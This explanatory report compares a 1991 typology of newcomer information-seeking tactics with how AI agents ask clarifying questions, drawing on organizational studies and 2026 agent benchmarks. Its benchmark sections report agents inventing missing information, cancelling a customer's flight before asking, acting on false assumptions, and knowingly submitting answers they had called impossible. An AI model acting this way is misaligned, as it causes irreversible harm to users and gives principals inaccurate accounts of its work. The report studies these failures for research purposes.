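# Miller and Jablin's newcomer information-seeking tactics and their counterparts in AI agents

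## The seven tactics and what is being compared

People who join an organization, or take a new role in one, have to find out a lot that nobody tells them. Researchers in organizational communication call these people newcomers, and call the ways they find things out information-seeking tactics. A much-used list by Vernon Miller and Fredric Jablin, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in January 1991, has seven tactics, from asking the boss outright to breaking a rule and watching what happens.

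Miller and Jablin's seven tactics describe how new employees seek information. Companies now also give office work to AI agents, which are language models that work toward a goal over many steps. An agent on its first task in a company lacks much of the information that a new employee lacks. This report examines how far the seven tactics also describe the ways an agent seeks it.

### The 1991 article

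When Miller and Jablin published *Information Seeking During Organizational Entry* in 1991, hardly anyone had studied how newcomers get the information they need to settle in. Plenty of research already covered what organizations do to newcomers, such as whether they train them in groups or singly, and on a fixed or open timetable. Researchers often call those practices "socialization tactics", which are different from the newcomers' own "information-seeking tactics". Miller and Jablin modeled the factors that might affect information seeking, described seven tactics, and offered propositions for other people to test. The article is theoretical, and its division of the behavior into seven tactics was a proposal that still had to be checked against how real newcomers behave.

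Jablin advised Miller's dissertation on newcomers' information seeking, which Miller completed for a 1988 doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin (Miller, *Vita*, 2018). Miller had moved to Michigan State University by the time the article came out. Jablin (1952–2004) was already well known in the field as an editor of the 1987 *Handbook of Organizational Communication*, and later held a chair in leadership studies at the University of Richmond. The vita lists both the original article and a 2006 reprint under a different title, "Newcomers' information seeking behaviors during Organizational encounter".

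Miller and Jablin draw on two older lines of work. One is uncertainty reduction theory, which Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed in 1975 to explain what strangers do when they first meet. It holds that people dislike being unable to predict each other and seek information until they can. Miller and Jablin applied this to the workplace, where newcomers seek more information when they are more uncertain and less as their uncertainty falls. This summary follows Harrison (2014), *What's It Supposed to Be?*, an Auburn University master's thesis that examines the 1991 article closely and applies it to contestants on the television cooking contest *Hell's Kitchen*.

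The other line of work is about surprise. Louis (1980), in *Surprise and Sense Making*, described three features of starting a job. Change is the plain difference between the old setting and the new one, such as a new rank or new working conditions. Contrast is personal, since two people who go through the same change will notice different things about it because each compares it with a different past. Surprise is a difference between what the newcomer expected and what happened. On Louis's account, people mostly rely on mental scripts for how events usually go, with little conscious thought. When a surprise breaks the script, they have to work out what happened. They can draw on past jobs, their own dispositions and purposes, what they have learned about the local way of doing things, or how other members interpret the event. Louis was mostly interested in how newcomers make sense of a surprise,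 while Miller and Jablin asked how they get the information they need to do so, and thought that people seek it in a "far more deliberate manner" when they are new than once they have grown used to the place.

### What newcomers want to know, and what it costs to ask

Suppose a new employee in a finance department has to pay an invoice for $4,200. The written policy requires two approvals for invoices of $5,000 or more and doesn't mention smaller ones. One approval may be enough, or the department may have always wanted two for every invoice without writing it down. The employee needs to find out which is true, and the supervisor knows. In this research, the supervisor is the primary source, the person best placed to answer.

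Miller and Jablin sorted the information that newcomers look for into three kinds, all of which can come up in one short conversation. *Relationship Between Information Seeking Tactics and Sense of Workplace Community* (Shin, 2004), a study of Korean employees, defines referent information as what people need in order to do the job, appraisal information as how well they are doing it, and relational information as how they stand with the others at work. The invoice question is a request for referent information. If the employee wonders whether last week's payments were in order, that is a question of appraisal, and if the employee worries that the supervisor is getting tired of the questions, that is a relational concern.

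Newcomers may avoid asking directly because asking has a social cost, which is whatever they expect to lose by seeking the information. "All communication involves costs or social exchange", Miller and Jablin wrote (quoted in Harrison). An employee who asks about approvals in the third week may look like someone who should already know, or may annoy a busy supervisor. Much of this cost involves face, the public image that a person wants to keep in an exchange with others. The person who answers can lose face too. A supervisor who does not know the department's own rule is embarrassed, so a tactful newcomer may phrase a question in a way that makes it easier to admit not knowing.

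The wish to know and the wish not to look foolish can therefore pull in opposite directions. Rajamäki and Mikkola (2020), in *Newcomers in the Workplace*, a textbook chapter, describe newcomers who are motivated to seek information and too embarrassed to request it. Most of the seven tactics make sense as ways around that problem. (Social cost is one of several things that Miller and Jablin thought would steer the choice of tactic, along with uncertainty, the available sources, the kind of information, and differences between people and workplaces.)

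### The seven tactics

The definitions here follow Harrison's paraphrase of the 1991 article, with a few additions from Rajamäki and Mikkola. The invoice examples are invented.

- An *overt question* is a direct request for the information, normally to the primary source. Newcomers who ask this way tend to be comfortable with both the person and the subject, and they get their answer quickly. The employee says to the supervisor, "Does this one need a second approval?"
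- An *indirect question* is a roundabout one: a hint, or a remark that is not grammatically a question at all. It protects the face of both people. The employee says, "I suppose the small ones can just go out", and the supervisor can put that right without either of them having to acknowledge that the employee didn't know.
- Going to *third parties* means getting the information from somebody other than the primary source. Newcomers do this when the primary source is away, or when they find the person or the topic hard to approach, and they also do it to check something they have already heard. Here the employee asks a colleague at the next desk.
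- *Testing limits* means creating a situation to which other people must respond, and then reading the response. In one version, "Garfinkeling", after the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, the newcomer breaks a rule on purpose to see how much it matters to the people who work there; in another, the newcomer departs from the guidelines to find out where a working relationship stands. The employee pays the invoice on one approval and waits to see if anybody objects.
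- *Disguising conversations* means hiding the search for information inside ordinary talk. The newcomer steers toward the subject with a joke or a bit of self-disclosure, and the other person usually has no idea that it is anything but chat. Over lunch, the employee complains about the paperwork at a previous job and lets a colleague get going on the paperwork at this one. The drawback is that the newcomer can't control where the colleague takes it.
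- *Observing* means watching particular things that other people do, without stepping in or asking, and perhaps copying them afterwards. It is discreet, so there is little face to lose. The employee watches what an experienced colleague does with a $3,000 invoice.
- *Surveillance* sounds like cameras and isn't. It is a broader kind of monitoring in which newcomers make sense of events after the fact, by fitting what they have noticed here together with what they remember from elsewhere. The employee recalls that two small payments came back last month, connects this with a grumble overheard in a meeting and with how the previous employer handled such things, and concludes that small invoices need two approvals after all.

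Some of these tactics are hard to tell apart. Pringle's *How do new employees learn workplace norms and organizational culture?*, a 2026 page from the University of Nevada, Reno, illustrates each tactic with requests for paid time off (PTO). Its example of an indirect question is to ask a supervisor, "What is the process of logging PTO requests?" This is still a fairly plain question, only more general than "How do I edit this request?" Harrison's description of indirect questions includes hints and non-interrogative remarks, so by that description Pringle's example might well count as overt.

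Observing and surveillance are even harder to tell apart, and many teaching accounts don't separate them. Pringle's page lists six tactics because it puts the two under one heading, with an example that covers both listening in on a manager's conversation and looking through old request forms. Shin identifies three major tactics (overt questions, indirect questions and third parties), and Miller (1996), in *An experimental study of newcomers’ information seeking behaviors during organizational entry*, found five. All seven are worth keeping for a comparison with agents, because looking up how a colleague handled one invoice differs from judging a new workplace by what one remembers of old ones, and an agent may not resemble a person equally in both.

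In a thesis covering 16 episodes of *Hell's Kitchen*, Harrison could count questions, hints and even deliberate mistakes, such as a contestant undercooking the risotto to see how the chef would react. Harrison had to leave out observing and surveillance because they happen in the newcomer's head. To judge what a contestant was doing, Harrison would have needed to interview the contestant afterwards.

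### The same job, done by an agent

An AI agent could also be given the $4,200 invoice. The agent is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to produce more. By itself, the model can only write, so the software around it supplies *tools*. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to search the mailbox, open a record in the accounting system or release a payment. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The agent's *trajectory* is the full record of messages, tool calls and results on one task.

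A model's *context window* is the most text it can take into account at once. Apart from what the model learned in training, the agent can use only what is in that window, such as the task, the policy document, and the emails it has opened. If the answer to the approval question is in a file the agent hasn't opened, the agent doesn't have it.

*Memory between sessions* is the biggest difference between an agent and a new employee. A model usually doesn't change as people use it. When a session ends, the contents of the context window are lost, and the next session starts afresh unless the software saved notes and reloads them. An employee who learns the approval rule on Tuesday still knows it on Wednesday, but an agent without saved notes starts every session as a newcomer, and this can continue for years. An agent with notes may start a session knowing things it never found out itself, because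 a different agent wrote them down.

*Logs* are records that software keeps automatically. The accounting system logs who approved each past payment, and an agent with permission to read those entries can go through hundreds of them before it does anything else. A new employee would be unlikely to spend a first morning that way. The agent's own trajectory is also a log. If the agent looks up how a colleague dealt with a similar invoice, anyone can read that lookup in the trajectory, whereas Harrison could not see what the contestants were watching.

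Finally, the *principal* is the person who gave the agent its task and can settle what was meant. In the example, this is the finance manager, who would also supervise the human newcomer. The supplier is not a principal, even if it has written "approved for immediate payment" on the invoice. An agent makes a *clarification request* when it asks its principal a question before or during the task. It can instead make a *stated assumption*, which means giving its interpretation and acting on it ("I am treating invoices under $5,000 as needing one approval"), leaving the principal free to correct it.

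### Act and reason

Resemblances between the two are easy to find, but similar actions can have different purposes. An agent that searches old approvals looks like an employee who watches a colleague. An agent that pays the invoice on one approval looks like an employee who is testing limits, and the payment looks the same in the accounts. The employee, though, pays in order to see whether anybody objects. If the agent paid because it took the policy to mean that one approval was enough, it was making a guess, perhaps a correct one, and wasn't trying to find anything out, so it won't look for anyone's reaction.

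Each tactic needs to be split into the *act*, which is what the newcomer does to get the information, and the *reason*, which is why the newcomer does that instead of simply asking. The reason is usually social cost, but sometimes it is practical, as when people go to a third party because the supervisor is on holiday. With overt questions, the newcomer does simply ask, because a direct answer is quick and the social cost seems bearable.

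A tactic therefore has a *full counterpart* if agents share both the act and the reason, a *partial counterpart* if they share only one, and *no counterpart* if they share neither. Nobody appears to have published a mapping of Miller and Jablin's typology onto AI agents, and this scale is this report's own.

The act is easier to check than the reason, because it shows up in the trajectory. The test for the reason is whether the agent's behavior depends on the consequences of asking, since testing whether it feels embarrassed would be hopeless. Suppose developers trained an agent with a small penalty for every question to the principal, and as they raised the penalty, the agent asked the manager less and sent more of its questions to other people in the department. That agent would share the newcomer's reason for going to third parties, whatever was or wasn't going on inside it. If another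 agent dropped hints at the same rate regardless of the penalty, perhaps because the text it learned from is full of people dropping hints, it would share the act of asking indirectly but not the reason, and the counterpart would be partial.

An agent may also have something like the newcomer's reason without acting as the newcomer does. For example, an agent that has learned to avoid questions may guess instead, and never hint or consult anybody.

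These verdicts can also go out of date. What an agent can do depends on its tools, and the drawbacks of asking depend largely on how its developers trained it. Both can change from one version of a product to the next.

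## What studies of newcomers show about the tactics

Since 1991, researchers have tried to find out whether Miller and Jablin's seven tactics are distinct, how often newcomers use each one, and whether using them helps people settle in. Newcomers use most of the tactics, but it is less clear that there are exactly seven, and there is little good evidence about which ones work.

### How many tactics there are

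Miller tested the division in 1996, in *An experimental study of newcomers' information seeking behaviors during organizational entry*. Miller thought earlier research had taken too narrow a view of what newcomers do to get information, and designed the experiment to test a broader one. Unlike a survey, an experiment lets the researcher change one circumstance at a time, such as who holds the information, and see whether newcomers switch tactics. The dissertation listed in Miller's vita was an earlier "quasi-experimental" study, which usually means one that compares conditions without randomly assigning people to them.

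Miller found five distinct tactics: overt questions, observing, third parties, indirect questions and testing limits. Newcomers chose among them according to the kind of information, its source, the social cost of seeking it, and their department. The effect of the department suggests that people's tactics depend partly on what their workplace makes possible, since someone who works alone in a stockroom, for example, has nobody to observe.

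Disguising conversations and surveillance are missing from the five, but newcomers may still do both. A study can fail to identify a tactic as distinct because people rarely use it, because their answers about it are hard to separate from their answers about another tactic, or because the researcher's questions don't cover it. These two would be hard to identify by any method. A newcomer may steer a lunch conversation toward paperwork without quite having decided to. Surveillance means piecing things together afterwards, and few people would remember doing that as separate from simply having paid attention.

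Two tactics can also be more or less distinct. Researchers often ask people how frequently they do various things, then check which answers rise and fall together. If everyone who hints a lot also consults third parties a lot, one score can cover both. In a Dutch survey of 207 newcomers, those who often asked experienced colleagues also tended to observe a lot, even though asking and observing seem like very different tactics. The correlation was .52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Presumably some newcomers want more information than others and use every tactic available to get it.

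Sturgis (1997), in *An Exploration of the Information Exchange Process*, used qualitative methods rather than a ready-made list to identify 17 information-seeking strategies that newcomers use. Earlier researchers had worked with two, three, five or seven. Sturgis also identified 34 verbal and nonverbal ways of passing information to newcomers. Colleagues tell newcomers a good deal without being asked, so a list of seeking tactics covers only part of how they learn a job.

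Other researchers use fewer categories. *Information‐seeking behaviour*, an article on organizational entry, uses only two, implicit and explicit. A common three-way division is observing, asking, and reading material such as memos and annual reports. Miller and Jablin's seven tactics don't include a separate tactic for reading, which is odd because the employee with the $4,200 invoice would probably start with the written policy.

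Miller and Jablin describe testing limits as deliberate, but newcomers can also do it by accident. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2024), a review in the *Journal of Management*, mentions research by Woo, Endacott and Myers on people who started their jobs remotely. These newcomers organized virtual small talk, searched digital repositories, and did some "unintentional limit testing". A newcomer who breaks a rule by accident and learns from the reaction gets the same information as one who breaks it on purpose.

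### When newcomers ask and when they watch

Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mainly by asking, but relied mainly on observation for other kinds of information, including what their role demanded, how well they were performing, and what the firm's norms and social life were like.

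The accountants' choice of source also depended on the subject. They relied mostly on supervisors for technical information, role demands and feedback on their performance, and mostly on peers for norms and social matters. Together, these results suggest that they learned how they were doing largely by watching their supervisors, for instance by noticing which files came back with corrections. That seems natural, since a new accountant would ordinarily ask how to record a lease but not whether they are any good at the job.

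The invoice question doesn't fit neatly into one of Morrison's categories. Based on these results, an employee who sees it as a technical matter would probably ask the supervisor, while one who sees it as local custom would be more likely to watch colleagues.

Morrison found that these patterns were stable over the six months. This is consistent with the theory that newcomers seek less information as they become less uncertain, because the mix of asking and watching could stay the same while the total amount of seeking fell.

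Ostroff and Kozlowski (1992) had studied a more varied group of 151 newcomers in a range of organizations, who filled in questionnaires after an average of 17 weeks on the job and again several months later. The newcomers relied on some sources more than others, and the sources differed in how much they mattered for what the newcomers learned. Most of the seven tactics don't specify a source. An employee can observe a supervisor or a peer, for example, and Ostroff and Kozlowski's results suggest that this choice may affect how much the employee learns.

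The Dutch survey, from the late 1990s, gives an idea of how much depends on the job. The newcomers worked in three organizations, as junior managers at a postal and telecom company, rank-and-file staff at a holiday resort, and IT professionals. They answered a translation of Morrison's questions about two months after starting and again eight months later, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). These are the average answers at two months:

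| | Junior managers (67) | Resort staff (89) | IT professionals (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking an experienced colleague | 4.19 | 4.44 | 3.02 |
| Asking the immediate supervisor | 3.90 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Asking support staff | 3.09 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Observing | 3.58 | 3.62 | 2.79 |
| Reading written material | 3.59 | 2.81 | 2.78 |

All three groups asked experienced colleagues more often than they observed, whereas earlier researchers had generally concluded that people watch more than they ask. But the resort staff observed more often than they asked their supervisors, so whether newcomers mostly ask or watch depends on who is available to ask and whether the newcomers are comfortable asking them. The IT professionals observed least. They usually worked at clients' premises, where there were few colleagues to watch, and they turned to support staff more than the other groups did.

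By the second questionnaire, the managers and the resort staff were observing more than before. Newcomers did not ask supervisors and colleagues less over time. The researchers had expected them to, because not knowing something gets more embarrassing the longer one has been in the job.

All these figures come from people describing their own behavior, which makes it especially hard to compare tactics. Someone may well remember how many questions they asked on a given day, but watching goes on all day and there is no obvious way to count it. People may also interpret "very often" differently, and some may not want to report that they broke a rule to see what would happen. The Dutch researchers acknowledged the reliance on self-report and called for more objective data.

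### Tactics counted in a television kitchen

Harrison counted what contestants said on screen in the ninth season of *Hell's Kitchen* rather than relying on self-report. Harrison classed 442 of their utterances, each roughly a sentence long, as information seeking. Of these, 378 (86%) were overt questions, 38 were indirect questions, 15 were disguised conversations, 6 tested limits, and 5 went to third parties.

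Harrison and a second coder first tested whether they could apply the categories consistently. Their agreement fell below the accepted minimum in a trial on four episodes, so they discussed their differences, trained more and tried again with four others. This time they reached a kappa of .84 for the choice of tactic. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Harrison then coded the remaining episodes alone. So people can learn to tell the spoken tactics apart with some practice.

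The small number of third-party questions depends on how they are defined. Contestants directed 321 of the 442 utterances at fellow contestants of equal standing and only 18 at their superiors, chiefly the head chef, Gordon Ramsay. Harrison classed most questions to a fellow contestant as overt, which is sensible if the cook at the next station is the person who knows when the fish will be ready. Harrison's example of a third-party question is asking John why Susan was upset. A researcher would get a much larger number by treating every question to a colleague that Ramsay could have answered as a third-party question.

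An edited competition is weak evidence about ordinary workplaces. The producers choose footage to entertain, so a deliberate mistake may be more likely to be broadcast than a dull question about oven temperatures or a hint too subtle for the audience to notice. Harrison also points out that the contestants work against the clock and have to coordinate dishes that must be ready at the same moment, which favors blunt questions. They also face elimination, so looking ignorant in front of Ramsay could lose them a job. A few people dominate the count, with one contestant producing 95 of the 442 utterances.

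Harrison reported a statistically significant relationship between the choice of tactic and the source. Ten of the 18 utterances to superiors were overt, compared with 273 of the 321 to peers, which fits the idea that people are less direct with superiors. But the numbers are too small for the result to be strong evidence. Harrison used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if tactic and source were unrelated. The test becomes unreliable when many expected counts are below five, as 22 of the 30 are here.

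Harrison had to leave out observing and surveillance, so the 86% is a share of spoken attempts to get information. If a contestant spent a whole dinner service studying the best cook in the room, that would not be counted. Disguised conversations are probably undercounted too, because the coder would miss the well-disguised ones.

For these reasons, Harrison's finding that chefs mostly asked doesn't contradict Morrison's finding that accountants mostly watched. The findings may even agree, since about 86% of the chefs' utterances sought information about the task, and technical information was the one kind that Morrison's accountants got mainly by asking.

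### Whether seeking information helps

The Dutch researchers also measured what the newcomers knew about their organization and how committed they felt to it. Observing and reading had the strongest relationships with knowledge and commitment. Newcomers who observed more at two months reported, at ten months, a better grasp of how to do their job and of the organization's jargon. Those who read more knew more about its goals and values and felt more committed to it. The researchers had expected asking supervisors and experienced colleagues to help most, and reading to help least, because so much of what a newcomer needs to know is unwritten.

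This result is modest, because observing and reading each predicted only two of the six outcomes, while asking supervisors and asking experienced colleagues each predicted one. Asking the supervisor predicted knowledge of the jargon about as well as observing did (standardized coefficients of .20 and .19). Together, all the kinds of seeking, gender and education explained only 5% to 14% of the variation in each outcome.

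Combining the three workforces is also a problem because the researchers adjusted for gender and education but not for which organization people worked in. The IT professionals observed the least, knew the least about their organization and were the least committed to it. Spending their days at clients' offices could explain all three. If so, observing would look helpful in the combined figures even if newcomers learned nothing from it.

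A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, can at least reduce the influence of any one workplace. Bauer and colleagues identified 256 studies that met their criteria and included 183 samples in the analysis. They looked at four signs that a newcomer is settling in: *social acceptance* by the people at work, *role clarity* (knowing what the job involves), *task mastery* (having the skills and confidence to do it), and *perceived fit* with the organization. Several of the same researchers had carried out a smaller meta-analysis of 70 samples, *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007). The correlations with information seeking were:

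| | 2007 | 2024 | People in the 2024 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptance | .16 | .25 | 7,092 |
| Role clarity | .17 | .23 | 8,069 |
| Task mastery | .14 | .19 | 3,847 |
| Perceived fit | not measured | .22 | 778 |

Newcomers who seek more information tend to be better adjusted, but only modestly. A correlation of .25 accounts for about 6% of the differences between people. The correlation between information seeking and task mastery also varied by country. It was .28 in places such as China, Greece and Japan, and .06 in places such as the United States, Australia and France.

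Other advantages that active newcomers have may explain some of the relationship. Bauer and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of information seeking while holding several of these constant, including proactive personality, support from mentors, and how systematically the organization introduces new people. Information seeking then had a small relationship with social acceptance (.11), and its relationships with role clarity (.07) and task mastery (.06) were no longer statistically significant.

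This result is surprising, because information seeking should above all help people learn what their job is. One possible explanation is that mentors supply much of the same information unprompted. Asking questions may also help newcomers get to know people, even when the answers aren't useful. Or feeling welcome could lead newcomers to ask more questions, rather than the reverse.

If questions help because they build relationships, then asking a colleague should help and silently watching one should not. The meta-analysis cannot test this because it treats information seeking as a single variable. Suppose a researcher measures asking and observing, finds them uncorrelated, and combines them with equal weight into one score that correlates .23 with role clarity. Each tactic might correlate about .16 with role clarity. Or asking might correlate .33 and observing not at all, or asking might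 correlate .45 while observing correlates −.12 and does slight harm. The combined score has the same correlation in all three cases, but they call for quite different advice to a new employee or to someone building an agent.

Some tactics may do harm. Finkelstein, Kulas and Dages reported in 2003 that newcomers who sought information covertly had relatively low role clarity and job satisfaction. The finding doesn't show whether covert tactics yield worse information or whether people resort to them in workplaces where nobody will answer their questions directly.

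## Overt questions and the agent's clarification request

An overt question is the simplest way to find something out, but newcomers tend to ask one when they are comfortable with both the person and the subject. Discomfort with either can stop them. An employee who gets on well with the supervisor may still not want to ask, "Was my work last week any good?" Another might be comfortable asking about invoice approvals, but not asking a supervisor who sighs at every question.

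Asking a question also gives the supervisor information. When an employee asks, "Does this one need a second approval?", the supervisor learns that the employee doesn't know the rule, has noticed that the policy doesn't mention small invoices, and is about to pay one. Admitting ignorance is embarrassing, but the rest is useful to the supervisor, who may reply that the company is in dispute with this supplier and nobody should pay it anything. An employee who silently watches colleagues avoids the embarrassment but gives the supervisor no reason to mention the dispute.

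An agent's clarification request reveals the same things as a newcomer's overt question. This information is probably more useful coming from an agent, because the manager can't see confusion on an agent's face and would otherwise have to read its trajectory to find out what it had misunderstood.

### From a gap to an answer

Agents make mistakes at every step of asking for clarification. An agent first has to notice that something is missing and judge that it can't fill the gap from the material it has. Then it has to word the question, decide whether to wait for the reply, and use the reply correctly.

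*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. Each task has a problem that only the user can settle, such as a request to attach "the note" about workouts when there are two, or a request for a larger shirt that is out of stock. Another language model plays the user. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of the tasks, and on 78.1% when the researchers put the user's answers into its instructions from the start. Most of its failures therefore came from not getting the information.

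The most basic failure Chen and colleagues describe is that the agent does not notice the gap and carries on as though the task were clear. In the invoice example, the policy does not cover small invoices, and an agent that takes this to mean one approval is enough sees no reason to ask.

The agent should fill many of the gaps it notices by searching the mailbox or opening the approval log, rather than by asking. A manager who keeps getting questions answered on the first page of the policy will soon stop reading them. But Chen and colleagues found that some agents recognized a problem and then made up the missing information.

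If the agent does ask, the wording affects whether the user can give a useful answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this using software bug reports with information removed. Users can easily answer "Can you provide more details?", but the answer doesn't help much, and most users can't answer "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" The questions that users could answer tended to be about things they could observe, at a suitable technical level. Of the missing details, error messages seemed to matter most to whether the agent fixed the bug, although the differences between kinds of information were too uncertain to rank them firmly.

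Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model to ask answerable questions about the details that mattered. A coding agent fixed as many bugs with the answers to the small model's questions as with the answers to GPT-5's, even though the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per bug and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The "user" was again a language model with access to the complete bug report, so real users might find some of these questions harder to answer.

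After asking, an agent can wait, work on whatever the answer won't affect, or state an assumption and proceed on it, but it shouldn't take a step it can't undo. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means it should refuse or ask. An agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, so one that always acts or always stops scores zero. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half.

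Some of the agents did stop and report the problem, but only after they had canceled a customer's flight and found no suitable replacement. The equivalent with the invoice would be to pay it and then ask whether it needed a second approval. Liu and colleagues also found that agents' ability to hold back was largely independent of their ability to do the tasks, so a more capable agent won't necessarily be better at knowing when to stop.

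An agent may get an answer and still use it poorly. Chen and colleagues saw agents follow the user's reply but forget a requirement from the original instruction. Other agents asked several questions at once and then mixed up the answers.

A new employee has to go through the same steps, but Miller and Jablin focused mainly on people who already know they lack information and are choosing how to get it. Social cost affects that choice. Many agent failures happen earlier, before the agent recognizes that it lacks information.

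### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents notice gaps in their tasks and ask about them. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, took 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks. Half involve changing the code of a real software project, and half involve writing a database query in SQL. Annotators then planted 1,131 gaps, called blockers, in these tasks, an average of 3.8 per task.

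Missing information accounts for 42% of these gaps. For example, one database task requires a count of "quick" pit stops in motor races but includes no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a query about countries in the Middle East, which people would list differently. The other 22% are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

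Each gap had to be realistic and have one definite answer that the agent could neither guess nor find in the material available to it. The researchers kept a task only if models solved it at most 5% of the time when they had no way to ask, and at least one model solved it reliably when it had all the answers. So when a capable model fails, it is probably because it didn't get the answers it needed.

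The agent asks questions by calling a tool named ask_human, but a language model answers them. The model compares each question with a list of the planted gaps and returns the stored answer if the question matches one. Otherwise, including when the question is very broad, it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers two gaps gets the answer to only one. When the researchers compared the model's decisions with those of human annotators, it had accepted 91% of the questions that the humans considered relevant, so agents lose some credit for reasonable questions.

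The researchers score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that hit a planted gap. *Recall* is the share of the planted gaps that the agent resolved by asking. The formula is:

Ask-F1 = (2 × precision × recall) ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each identify a different gap. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, but precision is only 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is (2 × 0.08 × 0.80) ÷ (0.08 + 0.80), or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, so asking many unnecessary questions lowers Ask-F1 much more than it would lower an average. If the agent had found the same four gaps with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%. An agent that asked only one question and identified a gap would have perfect precision but 20% recall, for an Ask-F1 of 33%.

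Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, although a wasted question and a missed gap rarely do equal harm. A needless question about the invoice takes half a minute of the manager's time, whereas a wrong guess could cost $4,200. Precision also depends on the annotators' list, because a sensible question about something they didn't plant counts as irrelevant. Chen and colleagues left precision out of their main score for that reason.

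Trinh and colleagues tested four models that were current in early 2026. In these results, a model solves a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts:

| | Solved with all answers supplied | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
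| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The two GPT models asked few questions, and more than half of those addressed a gap. On the database tasks, Gemini found many more gaps but asked an average of 6.6 questions per task. All the models found less than 40% of the gaps in the coding tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they default to common solutions, even when those are wrong for the project.

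The fall in tasks solved makes the agent's questioning look worse than it was, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. Suppose a model has a 61% chance of finding each gap, and a task has four. If the chances are independent, it will find all four in about 14% of single attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. This is close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6, which asked about most of the gaps, achieved on the database tasks.

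In another test, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and the ask_human tool, but took away its means of inspecting the database, running queries and looking up business information. The share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. Its detection of contradictions fell least, because the task description often contains both conflicting statements. The model mostly had to start work to discover the other kinds of gap. Similarly, a new employee can hardly ask about the rule for small invoices before reading the policy. So a company that has its agents ask all their questions before they start will probably miss most of the important ones.

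The researchers also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted confidently on mistaken assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 built a query around a database column that didn't exist, according to the business information it had been reading. By contrast, Claude sometimes wrote that a task was impossible, then submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues emphasize that Claude knowingly submitted bad work in 45% (9 of 20) of one class of failures on the database tasks. In those runs, Claude had no ask_human tool and so could not have asked. When it had the tool, the count was 8 of 20. This suggests that Claude can recognize a problem and still not ask about it, but 20 cases are too few to show how often that happens.

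Models can learn to ask better questions. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the model found more gaps, wasted fewer questions and solved more of the tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also improved on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests it learned something more general than a list of things to ask about databases. However, the researchers tested it on only 30 new tasks of each type.

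Newer commercial models do far better than the four in the table. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had these scores in early December 2026, apparently the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 |
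| Gemini 4 Carbon | 50.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 |

Some older models score higher on the leaderboard than they did in the original tests. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 24% to 38% across the two kinds of task. The testing has presumably changed, so comparing models within the leaderboard is safer than comparing leaderboard scores with the earlier table. On the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 solved twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6.

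Better asking may not explain all of the improvement. Newer models are also better at programming, and developers could have trained them on the 200 of the 300 tasks that are public. But these tasks are very hard to solve with a gap unresolved, so the leading models must be finding every gap in most of them at least once in three attempts, and the poor results of early 2026 no longer describe the best agents.

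According to Scale Labs, these agents' instructions also mention a knowledgeable human collaborator and direct them to use ask_human for anything they can't resolve themselves. An agent without such instructions might ask less.

### Recognizing ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, examined what models do without that invitation. They had ten models answer 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, and separately judge whether each question was ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

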